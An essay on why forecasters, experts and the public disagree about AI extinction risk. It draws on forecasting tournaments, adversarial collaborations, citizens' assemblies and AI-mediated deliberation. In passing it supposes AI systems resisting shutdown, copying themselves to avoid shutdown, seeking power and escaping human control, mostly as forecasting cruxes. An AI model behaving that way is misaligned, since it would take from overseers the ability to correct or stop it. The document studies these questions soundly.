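When evidence is technical, people will probably rely more on sources they already trust, so they can disagree even when they are all trying to be accurate. Clearer presentation sometimes helped people read tables of data about divisive subjects, but each of those tables had a correct reading, and no table shows whether a future AI system would resist shutdown.

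The effect of severe warnings is the hardest to predict. Volunteers who dreaded giving a speech became more responsive to bad news about other things. Warnings about AI, however, are bad news about the threat itself, which may make people defensive instead. People who are angry at whoever they blame may also side more firmly with their group.

### Four months of rewarded argument

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other participants forecast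 better.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. AI was among the subjects they disagreed about most. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

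They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesians. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they ran less risk of embarrassment. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future.

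Both findings could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities should make alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for the next few years. A person's own opinion is also some evidence of what other informed people think, so anyone with an unusual opinion will tend to overestimate how many others share it. To show that slow feedback causes bias, researchers would have to ask all participants the same question and vary how soon each expected to learn the answer.

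### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration between 22 people on AI risk alone. The figures below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. All the forecasts are medians.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
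|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
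| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the groups fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, but their discussions did not cause all of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain the result well either. Participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer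 would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average.

The researchers recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so we can learn little from the study about people with weaker opinions. They found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and careers to do the most good. Recruiting in other ways might have produced experts who were less worried or easier to persuade.

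### Why the two sides could disagree honestly

When disagreement is measured in percentage points, people can look stubborn even if they update as much as everyone else. The sceptics began at odds of about 1 to 999 and the concerned group at 1 to 3. Suppose both groups hear an argument that warrants a likelihood ratio of 2, and both give it full weight. The sceptics move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, while the concerned group moves from 25 to 40 per cent. Both groups have doubled their odds, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 points to about 40. A sceptic would need more than eight independent arguments of that strength to reach 25 per cent.

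Many participants had probably also heard the main arguments before. Even a good argument shouldn't change someone's view again once they have taken it into account.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous. A person could hold any of these views without belonging to a group that rewards its members for holding it.

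*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI on a popular podcast and sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It attributes the dispute about extinction mainly to disagreement about causes, in particular whether engineers can design a complex system to behave safely or its behaviour emerges in ways they can't control. Two people could agree on every published test result and still disagree about this.

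For both sceptics and concerned participants, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, which hints at the influence of groups. Participants may wish to conform, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Researchers could compare the two explanations by telling half the participants that their peers will see their forecasts and promising the other half that nobody will.

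### When some answers came in

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

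The experts had therefore given about two and a half times as much probability to what happened. That ratio does not settle the argument about extinction. The four results are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and simply predicting no change did at least as well as the typical individual. Accuracy also did not correlate significantly with how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

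Events may have done more than discussion to bring forecasters together. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after they first answered the question. On a scale where 8 means as important as electricity and 9 means as important as agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

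That question measures how much AI will matter, which people can agree on while disagreeing about its dangers. But the panel's forecasts of harm don't divide simply into alarmed experts and calm superforecasters either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent, and the median member of the public gave 35 per cent.

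Experts put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 far lower, at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some people who seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about how fast it will progress, which they can check much sooner.

### Lectures and citizens' panels

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event at which Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Respondents were told to assume that companies would proceed largely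 unimpeded.

Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This pattern would appear if newcomers updated honestly, since they have more to learn, but also if they heard a persuasive case that they lacked the knowledge to question. People also reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might have remembered knowing less than they did.

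The audience had chosen to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares, the book's co-author, measured the effect of his own talk. The study shows that an hour's discussion can change some people's views, but it can't show that their new views are more accurate.

Citizens' assemblies try to provide a more varied audience and more balanced information. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people made 20 proposals. The organisers surveyed 734 residents and chose a mixed panel from those who expressed interest, according to EPFL's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The panel met over two weekends in November 2025 with neutral moderators. Choosing from volunteers makes a panel easier to fill but leaves out people who would rather not discuss AI.

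Panels often discuss matters more immediate than extinction. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an assembly that wanted new commercial data centres to set up trusts for nearby communities, and private companies to show a public benefit before using Scottish health data. A panel can weigh who should benefit and who should bear the burdens without first agreeing on a forecast. Doing this well wouldn't show that the panel could judge whether an AI might escape human control.

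Unlike a deliberative poll, a list of proposals also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that some opinions changed substantially during Meta's community forum on AI and others didn't. It treated the unchanged opinions as considered judgments too, because participants kept them after the discussion. That is fair, so we shouldn't judge a panel by how many people change their minds.

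### AI as a mediator

An AI system could also run the discussion. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* identifies eleven ways to use AI over the course of an assembly. The best-known experiment on AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They published their results in *Science* in 2024.

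The procedure has four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. The system drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The members see the most promising drafts, rank them and criticise the winner.
4. The system uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers found the same in an online assembly that matched the British population.

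The system searches for statements that people will endorse, so its success measures agreement. Agreement may be what a group needs on a question of values, but on a question of fact the group could agree on something false or vague. For example, the sceptics and the concerned group in the institute's study might both have endorsed the statement that AI risk deserves serious attention, since some sceptics thought even a 1 per cent risk was high. Their forecasts would still have differed by a factor of more than 150. A useful experiment would have some groups discuss AI risk through the system, others discuss it through a human mediator, and others just read one another's opinions, then compare how private forecasts changed in each.

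### Loyalty to companies, movements and countries

People can have a side in the debate over AI risk for reasons other than party politics. Employees and shareholders of an AI company have reason to want its products to be both powerful and safe. If that wish shaped their forecasts, people in the industry should make different forecasts from other experts. But *Introducing LEAP*, with which the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in 2025, found no systematic difference between the two groups.

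AI company leaders are a special case because their forecasts also advertise their products. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated its speed, while superforecasters, the public and most experts underestimated it. So people can be nearly right even when they have an interest in the conclusion. But being right about speed doesn't make these leaders reliable about safety, where they have more to lose from bad news.

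People who work to reduce AI risk have interests too. Their salaries, friendships and reputations may depend on the danger being real, and donors who share their worries pay for much of the research. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried forecasters overestimated other people's worry, as we might expect of people who talk mostly to one another. But many members of the movement presumably joined because they were already worried, so comparing them with outsiders can't show whether membership changed their beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined.

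A critic who has spent years calling the warnings hype would also have something to lose by admitting a mistake. Superforecasters are the best-documented group of doubters, though they aren't a movement of critics. They changed their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts did, and we would expect the opposite from people defending a position. Critics who have stated their doubts publicly might behave differently, as people did in Tetlock's experiments once they had stated an opinion.

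National loyalty might affect whether people want their own country to accept limits. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety before innovation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

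China and the United States lead in AI, so their citizens may be protecting an advantage. They may also honestly doubt that the other country would keep an agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey can't separate these motives because it didn't vary how participants thought about a rival. A survey could separate them by describing an agreement as easy to verify to some participants and hard to verify to others. Easy verification should reduce honest doubt but not a wish to stay ahead.

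### Proposals for a better argument

Advocates could ask people without a party role to explain the risks. Jacobson and colleagues found that deference to nonpartisan experts helped early AI laws win votes from both parties. If both sides trust the messenger, distrust of the source is no longer an honest reason to reject a warning. But whoever chooses the expert may also be choosing the message, since one careful forecaster may put the risk at 0.12 per cent and another at 20 per cent. If a sceptic and a worried expert appeared together and explained where they differed, they would be harder to dismiss as spokespeople for one side.

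Opponents can also agree in advance on what would count as evidence. In psychology, Bowes and colleagues registered their tests of three rival hypotheses about political rigidity before collecting data. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help scientists on opposing sides of another dispute. Agreeing on a test makes it harder to explain away the result, because each side has already said what it would mean.

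For AI risk, such tests will probably settle only part of the argument. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative test, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 per cent expects a one in five chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower her estimate to about 6 per cent, and otherwise it would rise to about 30. The two groups' best tests were also mostly different. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A fair list of tests would have to include questions that matter to each side.

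Rewards for accurate forecasts work less well when they are delayed, and they cannot work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay them. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say, but this may encourage conformity over accuracy, as it did when Rathje and colleagues paid people to predict what their allies would like. This risk should be smaller if the forecasters come from opposing camps and nobody knows whose answers will count.

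Such questions are also easy to misread. *A major flaw* (2025) criticises a question that asked the institute's panel what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that nearly everyone will choose "slow" might not answer 60, so the answers aren't simply probabilities of each scenario. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem. *A major flaw* also objects that even the "slow" scenario described AI with nearly human abilities.

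AI forecasters might offer a way around human loyalties, but a person who distrusts the companies that make the models has a reason to distrust their forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less conventional ones, such as how one event would change the chance of another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic, was a 6 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2 per cent from the expert panel. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

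Mixed panels reach few people directly, and participants may later return to their earlier opinions, so panels may be more useful for advising a legislature than for changing what the public believes.

These proposals all aim to reduce conflict between parties, but that conflict can be useful. A voter with little time can learn from the parties' positions which candidate shares her values. An opposition party has a reason to look for failures that a united legislature might overlook, and an election can force politicians to decide something they would rather postpone. Reaching agreement can also mean weakening a law, as it did with Idaho's law on court software.

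Calls for a calmer debate can also favor one side. Delay helps people who want fast development and no new rules if companies can keep building while a panel meets, but it helps people who want a lasting pause if a government has already paused development. Calls for urgency can favor either side too, since someone who wants an emergency ban and someone who wants to beat China can both insist that there is no time to talk.

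Whether to wait depends partly on the very forecasts in dispute. Suppose a government has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right policy today and a 75 per cent chance after a year of deliberation. Let L be the chance that a decision in a year's time comes too late to matter. Waiting is better when:

0.75 × (1 − L) > 0.60

This is true when L is below 20 per cent. A sceptic who puts L at 1 per cent should support the panel, while someone who expects dangerous AI very soon and puts L at 30 per cent should oppose it, even if both care only about getting the policy right. A government could lower L by deciding now what it will do if an agreed test goes badly, and letting the panel deliberate about everything else in the meantime.
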